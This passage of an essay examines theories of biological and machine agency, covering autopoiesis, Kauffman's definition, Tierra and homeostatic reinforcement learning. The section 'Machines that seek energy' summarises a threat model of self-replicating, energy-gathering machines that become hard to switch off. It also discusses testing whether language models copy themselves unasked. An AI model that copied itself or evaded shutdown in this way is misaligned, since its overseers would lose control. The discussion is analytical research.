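The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the idea of autopoiesis to explain what makes a system living. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and set it apart from its surroundings. In *E. coli*, enzymes assemble the fatty molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together to react. Enzymes wear out, and the cell replaces them using energy that other enzymes extract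 from food. If any of these processes stopped for long, the rest would run down too. Theorists call this mutual dependence organisational closure. A cell that is closed in this sense still needs a constant supply of matter and energy from outside, because its parts decay.

The argument from closure to goals goes roughly as follows. A cell exists only as long as its processes continue. Whether they can continue depends on outside conditions, and the cell's own organisation determines which ones matter. Oxygen keeps some bacteria alive and poisons others because their metabolisms differ. So some conditions are good for a given cell and others are bad for it, whether or not anyone is watching. The philosopher Evan Thompson makes the same point about sucrose, which is food for a bacterium that can digest it, though nothing in the molecule's structure makes it food. By contrast, 20 °C is the right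 temperature for a thermostat to maintain only because a resident prefers it.

A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that staying alive is the cell's goal. The cell's processes also produce heat and waste, and nobody calls those its goals. Defenders can reply that keeping the cell alive explains why the processes exist, whereas producing heat and waste does not. Each process is there now only because the processes together have kept the cell alive so far. Immanuel Kant described an organism as "cause and effect of itself" in this sense.

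But a candle flame also helps to keep itself going, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Tomczyk asks what distinguishes a bacterium from a flame or a hurricane, which nobody regards as an agent. One answer is adaptivity, a notion from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. He points out that a cell could in principle produce itself in a steady broth but be unable to cope if the broth changed. Such a cell would be either alive or dead, and it would behave no differently in better conditions than in worse ones. An adaptive system responds to worsening conditions while it can still do something about them. *E. coli* tumbles more often as sugar becomes scarcer, long before it starves, whereas a flame that is running out of wax just shrinks.

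Philosophers who work on the theory of biological autonomy, including Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, define agency in terms of closure. In their view, the function of each part of an organism is what it contributes to maintaining the whole, and agency consists of the functions that manage the organism's interactions with its surroundings. This makes agency a biological phenomenon. Repairing DNA is a function of the cell but not an action, while swimming towards sugar is both. A plant growing towards light and a rabbit foraging are also acting. An adaptive agent can also change how it interacts with its surroundings. When glucose runs out, for instance, *E. coli* can start making the proteins it needs to take in and digest lactose.

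### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), also start from closure but do not require an agent to be alive. They complain that most definitions, including the one in the AI textbook, rely on words such as "perceiving" and "acting" that need explaining as much as "agent" does. They propose instead that an agent does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in a particular environment. From this they derive conditions they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

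Individuality means that the system sets itself apart from its surroundings, without needing an observer to pick it out. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them, and a gas has only the boundary its container gives it. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer, also an agent, would need another, and so on. *E. coli* meets this condition because it makes its own membrane and the machinery inside.

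Interactional asymmetry means that a system is an active source of its interactions with its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues give counterexamples to two simpler definitions. The first is that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and still acts when it tilts its wings to reach a branch. The second is that changes in an agent statistically predict changes in its surroundings, but a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in almost the same way after the first split second, and only the diver acts.

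They propose instead that an agent changes the terms on which it interacts with its surroundings. Let *S* be the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment. Each changes in a way that depends on both:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

These equations treat the two sides alike. The asymmetry comes from a condition *p*, which affects how *S* and *E* influence each other and which the agent sometimes changes:

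Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

The diver changes *p* by pushing off from the rock, after which gravity and air resistance determine the fall. In *E. coli*, *p* could be the direction the flagella turn, which determines whether the cell moves through the water or tumbles on the spot. By contrast, a cell doesn't control the exchange when water seeps into it by osmosis. A kitten also isn't acting when its mother warms it, even though the warmth is good for it.

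Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as a variable. For example, the direction of the flagella could just as well be part of *S*, which would remove the asymmetry from the equations. Kenton and colleagues' distinction between mechanism variables and ordinary ones has a similar problem.

Normativity means that the system regulates its interactions by a standard of its own, which it can fail to meet. A planet has no such standard, because it cannot fail to follow the laws of motion. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but it is not an action because it serves none of the person's norms. A bacterium's norm comes from its metabolism, which determines what the cell needs to stay alive.

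Together, these conditions describe a self-sustaining network of processes that adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help sustain it. Metabolism is one such network. Barandiaran and colleagues think that patterns of brain activity, habits or social customs might form others, so on their account life is sufficient for agency but not necessary.

*E. coli* meets the normativity condition less clearly than it seems to. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that it swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolise, and that mutants unable to digest galactose still swim towards galactose. The receptors detect the chemical whether or not it benefits the cell. If the water contained a useless attractant, the cell would swim up the gradient until it ran out of energy, much as the thermostat wired to a cooler keeps making a cold room colder.

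Barandiaran and colleagues use the example of a bacterium whose metabolism influences its swimming. They say that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, acts as an external constraint on the agent. They leave open how to treat a reflex that is useful but works independently of the rest of the organism, and much of *E. coli*'s chemotaxis looks like such a reflex. Chemotaxis is not fully independent of the rest of the cell, though, because the cell also has a receptor that responds to changes in its own energy production. Still, the need for sugar is more clearly the cell's own than the rule it follows to find sugar.

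### Scrambling what a system knows

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) offer a way to measure how much a system depends on information about its surroundings to keep itself going. They compare what normally happens to the system with what would happen if somebody scrambled the match between it and its surroundings. For example, some birds store food and remember where they put it. Moving them to random places would leave their memories intact but useless, and more of them would die within a year. Swapping rocks between fields makes hardly any difference to how fast they crumble. A hurricane needs warm water and cool air, but moving it to a different stretch of warm ocean would leave it in much the same state an hour later. Of the three, only the birds have information that helps them persist.

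In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's worked model, food lies in one of five places in a row, each equally likely. The agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits of information. It can eat food that is in its own place or the next one, so it does not matter whether the food is in place 2, 3 or 4. The agent only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between, and these have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The information it needs is therefore

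2 × (1/5) × log₂ 5 + (3/5) × log₂ (5/3) ≈ 1.37 bits.

Scrambling the remaining 0.95 bits would not harm the agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the useful part semantic information because it is the part that means something for the system.

A bacterium picks up information about where sugar is as it swims. The test would replace the signals from its receptors with signals unrelated to the sugar around it. The cell would then tumble at the wrong moments and find less food. For a mutant that swam away from food, the information would have negative value, since the mutant would do better with scrambled signals. A thermostat with scrambled readings would make the room too hot or too cold, but would last about as long as before. The measure therefore separates the bacterium from the thermostat, as the biological condition requires. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous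 agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information, which makes agency a matter of degree.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure persistence by the negative of Shannon entropy, not directly by the chance of survival. This quantity is high when a system is likely to be in one of a few states and low when its probable states are widely spread. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms would make a living cell, so the cell cannot stay alive unless its entropy stays low. But they acknowledge that a system can have low entropy and still be unable to maintain itself. They also accept that the scientist chooses this measure, the timescale and the boundary of the system, although they hope to find more objective ways of choosing.

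It matters where the system's boundary is drawn. Some thermostats switch on the heating to stop the pipes of an empty house from freezing. If somebody scrambled the readings, the pipes would burst, so the house and its thermostat together presumably have some semantic information. Yet the house does not build or repair itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test requires only that information help a system to last, which is a weaker requirement than closure. They intend the test to apply to non-living systems too, and suggest that a high level of semantic information is necessary for life but perhaps not sufficient.

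### Do ordinary AI systems meet the three conditions?

Longin argues that AI systems of every kind, from hand-written expert systems to programs that learn, already satisfy Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. An observer can distinguish such a system from its surroundings by its hardware or software, and the system must be able to make the same distinction to interact with its surroundings. It is an active source because it uses computing resources and, at least in most cases, makes a statistically significant difference to its environment. It follows norms because programmers give it a goal, such as minimising errors or maximising reward.

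Barandiaran and colleagues had already answered the claim about individuality. In their view, people treat a robot as a single thing either because its parts hold together mechanically or because the whole does a job that somebody finds useful. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who contrasted the identity people grant to an artefact with the identity an organism has in its own right. A robot's casing separates it from the room, but an engineer designed that casing and a factory made it.

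Longin's point about the system's own perspective is stronger, since a robot arm may well need a model of its own dimensions to avoid hitting itself. But representing a boundary is different from producing one, as a bacterium does. The arm would keep its shape for years with the power off, whereas a bacterium would decay if its metabolism stopped for good.

Longin interprets asymmetry in terms of energy and statistics, but the examples of the gliding bird and the diver count against both interpretations. He could probably make his case without them, because a robot that adjusts its grip on a glass changes the terms of the interaction. His case for normativity has a more serious problem. He summarises the definition as requiring a system to generate its own norms, and a goal supplied by programmers does not meet that requirement. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that a system that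 only optimises an externally fixed function should not count as a model of agency.

Longin's claim therefore misapplies their definition, but it is still open whether the definition sets the right requirements. The regress of observers does not by itself show that an agent must produce its own boundary. Two boulders in a field are separate objects whether or not anyone is there, although neither made itself, and a robot whose parts are bolted together is one object in the same way. The requirement needs a further argument, and the best candidate is the one about norms. If a robot has no processes that must continue for it to exist, it is hard to see how anything could be good or bad for the robot itself.

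Tomczyk argues that an agent need not be alive as a whole. A person together with a device that helps them think can meet the conditions, and so can some groups, but only because they have living parts. By this reasoning, a firm that includes its employees and software might qualify, but the software alone would not.

### Behaviour that does not keep the agent alive

Some strains of *E. coli* make colicins, toxins that kill competing bacteria. In many of these strains, the cell that releases the toxin bursts and dies, while its relatives, which are immune, benefit from having fewer competitors. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies too. Neither behaviour helps maintain the organism that performs it.

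Barandiaran and colleagues' formal definition applies to one kind of interaction at a time. A system is an agent in an interaction only if it adjusts that interaction in a way that helps maintain some of its own processes. A cell that bursts maintains none of its processes, so by this definition it is not acting. That may be acceptable to say about a bacterium, but it would be strange to say about a prisoner on hunger strike, since refusing food is as clearly an action as eating it.

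One could explain such behaviour by the larger system it maintains. A honeybee colony builds its comb, controls its temperature and raises new workers, and a sting may help to keep the colony going. On this account, the agent is the colony, and the bee is more like a white blood cell that dies fighting an infection. This does not explain the prisoner's behaviour, since the prisoner may be trying to bring down an institution rather than preserve anything.

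Barandiaran and colleagues can answer differently, because they allow norms to come from self-sustaining patterns other than metabolism. A smoking habit, for example, maintains itself because each cigarette feeds the craving that leads to the next, even as it damages the smoker's health. The prisoner's convictions might similarly form a pattern that eating would undermine. However, such a pattern need not belong to a living body. Barandiaran and colleagues welcome this as an opportunity for robotics, but it means that the biological condition cannot be relied on to exclude machines just because they are not alive.

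On a weaker view, an agent must have some goals that come from keeping itself in existence, but it can have other goals and even act against its own survival. This fits the prisoner well, because going without food is a sacrifice only for someone who needs it. It seems the most plausible version of the biological condition. However, it makes self-maintenance a requirement for being an agent and no longer uses it to explain what each action is for, so something else would have to explain why the cell bursts.

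### Agents, or only like agents?

Some biologists and philosophers doubt that a bacterium has goals. Okasha distinguishes the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that treating them as agents is useful. A biologist may say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she knows it will not survive and does not want to waste resources on it. This can be a good way to describe why natural selection favoured the behaviour, even if the rat knows none of this. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Okasha says that "agency" often seems to be "no more than a fancy synonym" for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different circumstances, which biologists have always recognised.

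James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne go further in *Biological agency* (2025). They argue that the case for studying organisms as agents is theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. In their view, goal-directedness in simple organisms is just adaptation. An organism's "goals" are the outcomes that increase its inclusive fitness, which is its success in passing on its genes, counting the copies that its relatives carry. *E. coli* swims towards sugar because cells that did so in the past left more descendants, and its signalling pathway explains how. Adding that the cell swims "because of its agency" would explain nothing more, just as appeals to a vital force in living things explained nothing in the 18th century. They also object that explaining behaviour by a goal is circular unless one can detect the goal independently of the behaviour's outcome.

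The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that agency is a phenomenon to explain, not an alternative to explanations by mechanism or natural selection. Photosynthesis is real even though it consists of molecular steps. Hunger evolved because it is useful, but its usefulness does not explain how a brain produces it. Natural selection explains why foxes in general chase hares, but whether a particular fox chases a particular hare depends on how hungry the fox is, how dangerous the chase looks and whether the fox has young to tend. Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how organisms set such goals and resolve conflicts between them.

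Ball is right that chemotaxis could still be goal-directed even though it has a mechanism. But he has not shown that biologists need a general theory of agency, and Quanta Magazine concedes that no proper one exists yet. One of his examples supports the sceptics. He says that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues a bacterium much as a fox pursues a hare, but with simpler feedback between sensing and movement. Phages cannot propel themselves, however, and drift until they bump into a host. DiFrisco and Gawne had used an imaginary chase between a phage and a bacterium to warn that people readily see purpose where there is none.

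Closure offers an answer to the charge of circularity because it gives a standard for success and failure that does not depend on the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A biologist can find out what a cell needs by withholding nutrients and seeing whether it dies, without watching where it swims. The same experiment would show that a useless attractant is not good for the cell, even if the cell reliably swims towards it.

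Closure is also a different standard from natural selection. If chemists assembled an exact copy of an *E. coli* cell from simple molecules, the copy would have no ancestors. If goals come only from past selection, it would therefore have no goals, even though it would swim towards sugar and starve without it. Closure gives the more believable answer, because sugar would be good for the copy from the start. Selection gives the better account of the cell that bursts to release colicin, because the cell's death helps relatives that carry the same genes. If bursting has a goal at all, the goal concerns those relatives, and studying how the cell maintains itself would not reveal it.

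## Self-copying programs and sterile animals: is reproduction required?

A bacterium that bursts to poison its competitors keeps none of its own processes going, but it helps its relatives to reproduce. Reproduction might therefore belong in an account of agency, in one of three ways. The *capacity claim* is that an agent must be able to reproduce. The *ancestry claim* is that an agent must come from a lineage that reproduced, whether or not it leaves offspring itself. The *goal claim* is that an agent must have reproduction among its goals. Something can meet one of these requirements without meeting another. For example, a neutered dog cannot have puppies, although its ancestors reproduced. The first cell that ever divided met the capacity requirement but not the ancestry requirement, because it had no ancestors.

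### Kauffman's definition

In *Molecular autonomous agents*, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman (2003) asks what a physical system must be like to act on its own behalf, as a bacterium seems to do when it swims towards sugar. He proposes that an autonomous agent is a system that can reproduce itself and perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle.

A work cycle is a series of steps that turns a flow of energy into work and returns the device to its starting state, so the cycle can repeat. Kauffman's example is the Carnot engine, an idealised engine in which a cylinder of gas with a piston stands between a hot body and a cold one. He adds a handle for moving the cylinder. The operator first slides the cylinder against the hot body, and heat from it keeps the gas hot as the gas expands and pushes the piston out. Halfway through the stroke, the operator moves the cylinder away from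 both bodies, and the gas cools as it keeps expanding. The operator then slides the cylinder against the cold body and pushes the piston back in, and the cold body absorbs the heat this produces. Halfway back, the operator moves the cylinder away again and keeps pushing, which warms the gas to its original temperature.

Hot gas pushes harder than cold gas resists, so each cycle yields a surplus of work. If the engine takes in heat *Q* from a body at temperature *T*₁ and gives off heat to a body at *T*₂, both in kelvin, the ideal surplus is

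*W* = *Q*(1 − *T*₂/*T*₁)

With bodies at 400 K and 300 K, every 100 joules of heat yield 25 joules of work, and the other 75 pass to the cold body. Kauffman stresses that the cycle joins expansion, which happens by itself, to compression, which does not. The operator's hand must also time the steps, as the gears do in a real engine. Kauffman (2003), in *The Adjacent Possible*, gives the bacterium's spinning flagellum as a living example.

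Kauffman also describes a hypothetical chemical system that would meet the whole definition. A strand of DNA six units long joins two three-unit pieces into a copy of itself. The breakdown of an energy-rich molecule, pyrophosphate, drives the copying further than it would otherwise go, and energy from light then rebuilds the pyrophosphate. Chemical feedback makes the two reactions take turns. The chemist Günter von Kiedrowski had made the copying part work in 1986, but without the energy cycle. In 2003 Kauffman expected someone to build a complete system within about 10 to 20 years.

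The definition requires both a work cycle and self-reproduction, so it excludes car engines, which perform work cycles but do not make more engines, and von Kiedrowski's DNA, which copies itself but performs no work cycle.

### The mule and the worker ant

A mule, the offspring of a donkey and a horse, is almost always sterile. Yet a thirsty mule that walks round a fence to reach a trough is acting on its own behalf if any animal is. Gershenson's *Comments to “Investigations” by Stuart Kauffman* uses mules and worker ants as examples of living things that do not reproduce. In some ant species, including fire ants, the workers have no ovaries.

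Gershenson considers the reply that the real organism is the ant colony, which does reproduce. But even if the colony is an agent, the ant could be one too. A worker that can't drag a crumb over a twig may pull it around the side instead, and the colony has no part in that adjustment. The reply also doesn't apply to mules, which don't live in colonies.

The mule and the worker ant are counterexamples to the claim that an agent must be able to reproduce. A defender could reply that the mule's cells divide, so the mule consists of things that reproduce. But that would make the cells agents, whereas the mule as a whole walks to the trough. The defender could instead require only that an agent belong to a kind whose members normally reproduce. This would include a neutered dog but still exclude mules, which normally do not reproduce.

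Kauffman says that definitions are useful or useless, not true or false, and he allows for "weird special cases" even among free-living cells. But he introduced his definition to pick out systems that act on their own behalf, and it misses some clear examples. It also doesn't need reproduction to exclude car engines. Kauffman and Roli (2025), in *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?*, point out that a cell builds the parts that channel its energy, whereas a car does not build its cylinders. A mule is sterile but rebuilds its own tissues, so this difference separates it from a car too. Kauffman and Roli nevertheless keep reproduction in their account of cells as agents, and add that an agent must make decisions that are good or bad for it.

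Other accounts give reproduction a smaller role. Barandiaran (2026), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces the most basic kind of agent to a protocell, a simple forerunner of the cell, whose interactions with its surroundings keep it alive. According to *Naturalizing relevance realization*, natural agency depends on an organism's ability to manufacture itself, and a cell must pass its organisation on to later generations "if we want it to evolve". On this view, reproduction explains how mules came to have eyes and legs, but a mule can use them to reach water without evolving any further.

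### Purposes that come from ancestors

The ancestry claim holds for mules and worker ants, since their parents reproduced. Its main support is a theory of biological purpose that the philosopher Ruth Millikan and others developed in the 1980s. On this theory, the purpose of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Kauffman illustrates the idea with the heart, which pumps blood and also makes sounds. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which is why animals have hearts today. The sounds made no such difference, so pumping is the heart's purpose and the sounds are a side effect. The theory also explains how a trait can fail. A stopped heart still has the purpose of pumping, because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping.

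By the same reasoning, an organism can have goals. Horses and donkeys that looked for water when they were dehydrated left more foals than those that did not. The mule inherited this tendency, so the goal of its walk is to get water. A worker ant's foraging has a goal for a similar reason. Queens founded more new colonies when their workers foraged well, even though the workers left no offspring.

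The theory works well when an animal finds a new way to reach an old goal. In a story Kauffman tells, a squirrel with odd flaps of skin jumps from a tree to escape an owl and finds that she can glide. Her jump had a goal, because selection had long favoured escaping from predators. Selection had not yet favoured the flaps for gliding, so gliding was not their purpose on that first flight.

The selection theory is less plausible for an animal that has no ancestors, as it is for the imaginary *E. coli* cell assembled from simple molecules. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact duplicate of himself. If the lightning produced a duplicate mule instead, it would walk to the trough just as the original would, but on the selection theory its walk would have no goal. This case defeats the claim that acting requires ancestors. Everything that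 moves the duplicate's legs is the same as in the original, so if the original is acting, it is very hard to believe that the duplicate is not.

Millikan's answer to such cases is that the theory describes what purposes are in the actual world, just as chemists who say that water is H₂O need not worry about an imaginary liquid that merely looks like water. This is a good defence of the theory as an account of why hearts exist, but a weaker defence of the ancestry claim, which is about what an animal is doing now. The actual world also contained a case much like the duplicate, because no earlier organism produced the first organisms. Kauffman and Roli suggest that the first reproducing sets of molecules may have come together as a chance local fluctuation. If one of the first cells and its unchanged granddaughter both moved towards food, it would be odd to say that only the granddaughter had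 a goal.

Kauffman and Roli, much like Moreno and Mossio, define a part's purpose by what it does to sustain the whole, not by its history. By this definition, the duplicate's heart is for pumping blood and not for jiggling the fluid around it. The definition has awkward cases too, since a heart murmur may save a patient's life by leading a doctor to operate, even though murmuring is not a purpose of the heart.

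The goal claim is ambiguous. If it means that the agent itself must aim to reproduce, people who decide never to have children are counterexamples, and most animals may be too, since a dog that seeks a mate presumably isn't trying to produce puppies. If it means only that selection shaped the agent's behaviour because that behaviour helped its ancestors to reproduce, it is no longer separate from the ancestry claim, and the duplicate is a counterexample to both. Reproduction can still be one of an organism's goals, as it may be for the bacterium that bursts, but an agent doesn't need to have that goal.

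### History and precariousness

Some biologists use ancestry as part of a case against machine agency. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue that organisms differ from machines in several connected ways. Organisms are historical, because earlier organisms produced them. A flame, by contrast, can start spontaneously, and one can study it without knowing about earlier flames. Organisms are also precarious, because they must keep finding food and avoid becoming food for others. They make their own material, whereas people design and build the hardware on which a program runs. Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, and that a machine's apparent agency comes from the people who made it.

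This argument depends less on history than on precariousness. Soto and Sonnenschein deny that viruses are agents, since a virus can do nothing by itself and needs a host cell to replicate. But viruses have a long evolutionary history, so history is not enough for agency, and the duplicate mule suggests that it is not necessary either. The duplicate would still be precarious from its first moment, because it would die without water. Most computer programs face no comparable threat. If the argument works, it is because of what a system must do to stay in existence, and a machine might one day have to do that too.

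Soto and Sonnenschein also argue that an organism's functions are inseparable from its materials. A hammer can be made of steel or wood, they say, but the molecules of life can't be substituted in this way. This is too strong as a general rule, since surgeons can replace heart valves with mechanical ones made of carbon and metal that keep blood flowing in the right direction. A mechanical valve doesn't grow or repair itself, which again suggests that self-maintenance matters more than the particular material.

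### Tierra

Software can have a history of reproduction too. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray filled with self-copying programs. Its memory, which he called the soup, usually held 60,000 instructions. The programs used a language of 32 different instructions, and each program had its own simulated processor. They competed for processor time, which Ray compared to energy, and for memory, which he compared to space. When memory ran short, a routine called the reaper removed programs. Random errors occasionally changed the code.

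Ray wrote the first program himself. It was 80 instructions long and did nothing but reproduce. It located its own beginning and end, obtained a block of memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time, released the copy to run on its own, and then repeated the process. According to Ray (1995), 48 of the 80 instructions performed no operation and served only as markers. To jump to another part of its code, a program searched for the nearest marker with the opposite pattern. For example, a jump followed by 0001 led to the nearest 1110.

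This way of searching made parasites possible. One typical parasite was 45 instructions long and had no copying procedure. When it searched for one, it could find a neighbouring program's procedure and use that to copy itself. It could not overwrite its neighbour, because each program could write only in its own memory. Ray had not planned for parasites. In Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, he said that immune hosts and "hyper-parasites" that stole energy also appeared. The smallest program needed only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, while the largest had over 23,000.

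Most of these programs could reproduce, all of them descended from programs that had reproduced, and selection gave their features purposes in Millikan's sense. The purpose of immunity, for instance, was to resist parasites. Yet an individual program was hardly more of an agent than a thermostat. It carried out its instructions in order, and if Ray had changed the simulated computer so that the instructions for copying erased the copy, it would have kept erasing copies. A mutation might have produced a descendant that could still copy itself, but then the population would have adapted, not the program. The program also did nothing to maintain itself, since its code stayed in memory until something removed or altered it.

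Tierra is a counterexample to the idea that reproduction and a history of selection are enough for agency. It does not refute any of the three claims, which are only that reproduction is necessary. It also shows that a machine's software can have the kind of history that Soto and Sonnenschein find in organisms, although a person wrote the first ancestor. In other experiments, self-copying programs arose without a person writing their ancestor. Kauffman and Roli describe how Walter Fontana kept 50,000 short programs in a simulated vat, let them act on one another to produce new ones, and removed programs at random. Programs that copied themselves took over. When Fontana banned these, groups of programs emerged whose members produced one another.

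Ray was defining life rather than agency. He considered a system alive if it could replicate itself and evolve without a fixed limit, and said that he wanted to synthesise life rather than simulate it. Gershenson raises two difficulties: artificial evolution tends to get stuck once programs have exploited everything in their simple surroundings, and Kauffman's definition excludes Tierra's programs because they perform no physical work cycle. The computer uses electricity, but the "energy" for which the programs compete is only a share of its processing time. Gershenson thinks this exclusion may reveal a fault in the definition, which limits life to physical systems. The same limit may be an advantage in defining agency, because a system that needs energy to keep going has something to lose.

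### Machines that seek energy

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, applies Kauffman's definition to machines that do not yet exist. The paper appeared in the same special issue of the journal *Organisms* as Soto and Sonnenschein's, but Hossaini is less confident than they are that machines will remain tools. Hossaini argues that intelligence by itself doesn't motivate a system to do anything, and that evolution produced agency in bacteria long before it produced thought. A machine that gathered its own energy and built its own replacements could therefore be an agent "well below superintelligent levels", and even below human intelligence. It could spread like zebra mussels, which cause great damage without any plan. As evidence that simple machines can do a lot, Hossaini cites a crude 1998 robot that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects with a small neural network,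 though it could not copy itself.

Hossaini is right that such a machine would not need much intelligence to be an agent, at least if the biological condition is the right one. But the example of the mule, which cannot reproduce, suggests that the machine would not need to copy itself either. A single machine that had to find energy and repair itself to keep existing would have as good a claim to agency as one that also built others. Reproduction would matter mainly because it would make the machines more dangerous. A growing population is harder to switch off than one machine, and copies with small differences could evolve in ways nobody intended. Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from gathering energy directly from their surroundings, and energy audits to detect any that already do. Read literally, the standards would also cover a solar-powered garden lamp,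 which gathers energy but does not search for it.

Researchers have also tested whether language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can copy themselves. A model that does so because a user told it to has shown an ability, but the request explains the copying, and the same model might have copied a spreadsheet if asked. It would be better evidence of a goal of reproducing if the model copied itself without being asked and tried another way when the first one failed. Even then, it might be making copies only to finish some other task sooner. An experimenter could check by making the copies useless for that task and seeing whether the model still made them.

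## Robots and simulated creatures with needs

A thirsty mule must find water or die. Most computer programs have no such need, but since the 1940s researchers have built machines with something like needs, and some have asked whether such a machine could have goals of its own.

### A machine that rewires itself

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed the homeostat in March 1948 at Barnwood House Hospital in Gloucester. It consisted of four Royal Air Force bomb control units, each with a magnet on top that could swing to either side of a central position. Each unit sent the others a current that depended on where its magnet was, so a push on one magnet could set all four moving.

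*A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* gives an equation for this motion. If *x*₁ to *x*₄ are the magnets' distances from the centre, then in simplified form

acceleration of *x*₁ = *a*₁₁*x*₁ + *a*₁₂*x*₂ + *a*₁₃*x*₃ + *a*₁₄*x*₄ − velocity of *x*₁

and similarly for the others. The last term is friction. The weights, *a*₁₁ and so on, determine how hard and in which direction each magnet's position pushes the first one. Suppose the first unit is on its own, so that only *a*₁₁ matters. If *a*₁₁ is −0.5, a magnet that swings to the right gets a push to the left and eventually settles at the centre. If *a*₁₁ is +0.5, it gets a push further to the right.

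Ashby set limits on how far the magnets could swing. He called quantities with such limits essential variables, by analogy with body temperature or blood sugar. When an essential variable crosses its limit, a switch picks new weights at random. If the variable crosses the limit again, the switch picks again, until the machine finds a wiring that keeps every essential variable within bounds. Ashby called this way of becoming stable ultrastability. With a single unit and as many negative weights as positive ones, the search takes two picks on average. Each unit's switch had 25 positions, so the whole machine had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible wirings.

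Unlike the thermostat wired to a cooler, the homeostat changes its policy when the effects of its actions change. If somebody reverses a connection so that a corrective push becomes a harmful one, a magnet leaves its bounds and the machine tries other wirings until it finds one that works. It does this without identifying the faulty connection or remembering which wirings have failed.

However, the homeostat's continued existence does not depend on its essential variables. A magnet that swings too far only trips a switch, whereas a person whose blood sugar falls far enough dies. Ashby could have chosen different limits, and the homeostat would have kept its magnets within them just as well.

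Di Paolo (2006) describes a light-seeking robot based on the same principle. Its essential variables are the activities of its artificial neurons, and a neuron's connections change when its activity leaves a set range. If an experimenter swaps the robot's left and right light sensors, the robot turns away from the light. This pushes the neurons' activity out of range, so their connections change, and in time the robot approaches the light again. But keeping the neurons within range need not involve light. Di Paolo had used artificial evolution to select controllers in which stable neurons and approaching light went together. With other connections, the neurons might have been just as stable while the robot stayed in the dark.

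### Reward as reduced need

The homeostat reacts only after something has gone wrong, but an animal can learn where food is and go there before it is starving. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) explains this by combining the regulation of bodily states with reinforcement learning. Its model calculates the reward from the body's needs, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given.

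The model represents the body by a list of variables, such as temperature and glucose level, and gives each a set point, which is its ideal value. The drive *D* measures how far the body is from its set points:

*D* = (|*h*₁\* − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*h*₂\* − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

Here *h*₁ is the current value of the first variable, *h*₁\* is its set point, and *m* and *n* are numbers that shape the response. The reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

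reward = *D* before − *D* after

Suppose a robot has one need, to keep its battery at a set point of 100, and *m* and *n* are both 1. If the robot finds a charger and the battery rises from 60 to 80, the drive falls from 40 to 20, so the reward is 20. If the robot then moves around until the battery is back at 60, the drive rises to 40 again, so the reward is −20.

Keramati and Gutkin get a better match with animal behaviour when *n* is greater than *m* and both are greater than 1. For example, if *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the shortfall. Charging from 60 to 80 then earns a reward of 1,600 − 400 = 1,200, while charging from 80 to 100 earns only 400. The same amount of charge earns three times as much when the battery is emptier, much as food is more rewarding to a hungrier rat. Needs also compete. If the robot is also overheating by 40 degrees, charging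 from 60 to 80 earns only about 613, so it has less reason to charge before it cools down.

An agent of this kind must also give more weight to near rewards than to distant ones. Suppose one robot charges from 60 to 80 and stays there, while another lets its battery fall from 60 to 10 and then charges it to 80. The first receives 20 and then nothing, and the second receives −50 and then 70. Both totals are 20, although the second robot nearly stopped. If a reward counts for 0.9 as much one step later, the first robot's total is still 20, but the second's is −50 + 63 = 13. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with such discounting, the policy that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time.

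The model also explains why animals sometimes disturb a normal bodily state. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after a warning signal. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. A thermostat that reacts only to the current temperature could not do this, but Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to, because a little warming beforehand made the total deviation smaller.

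An animal has to estimate how much a food will help before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it does so by taste and smell. This would explain why food injected into a vein is not rewarding in the same way as food that is eaten, and why animals seek out saccharin, a sweetener without calories. A robot with a faulty battery gauge could make a similar mistake, learning to do whatever raised the reading even if this left the battery empty.

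### Whose set point is it?

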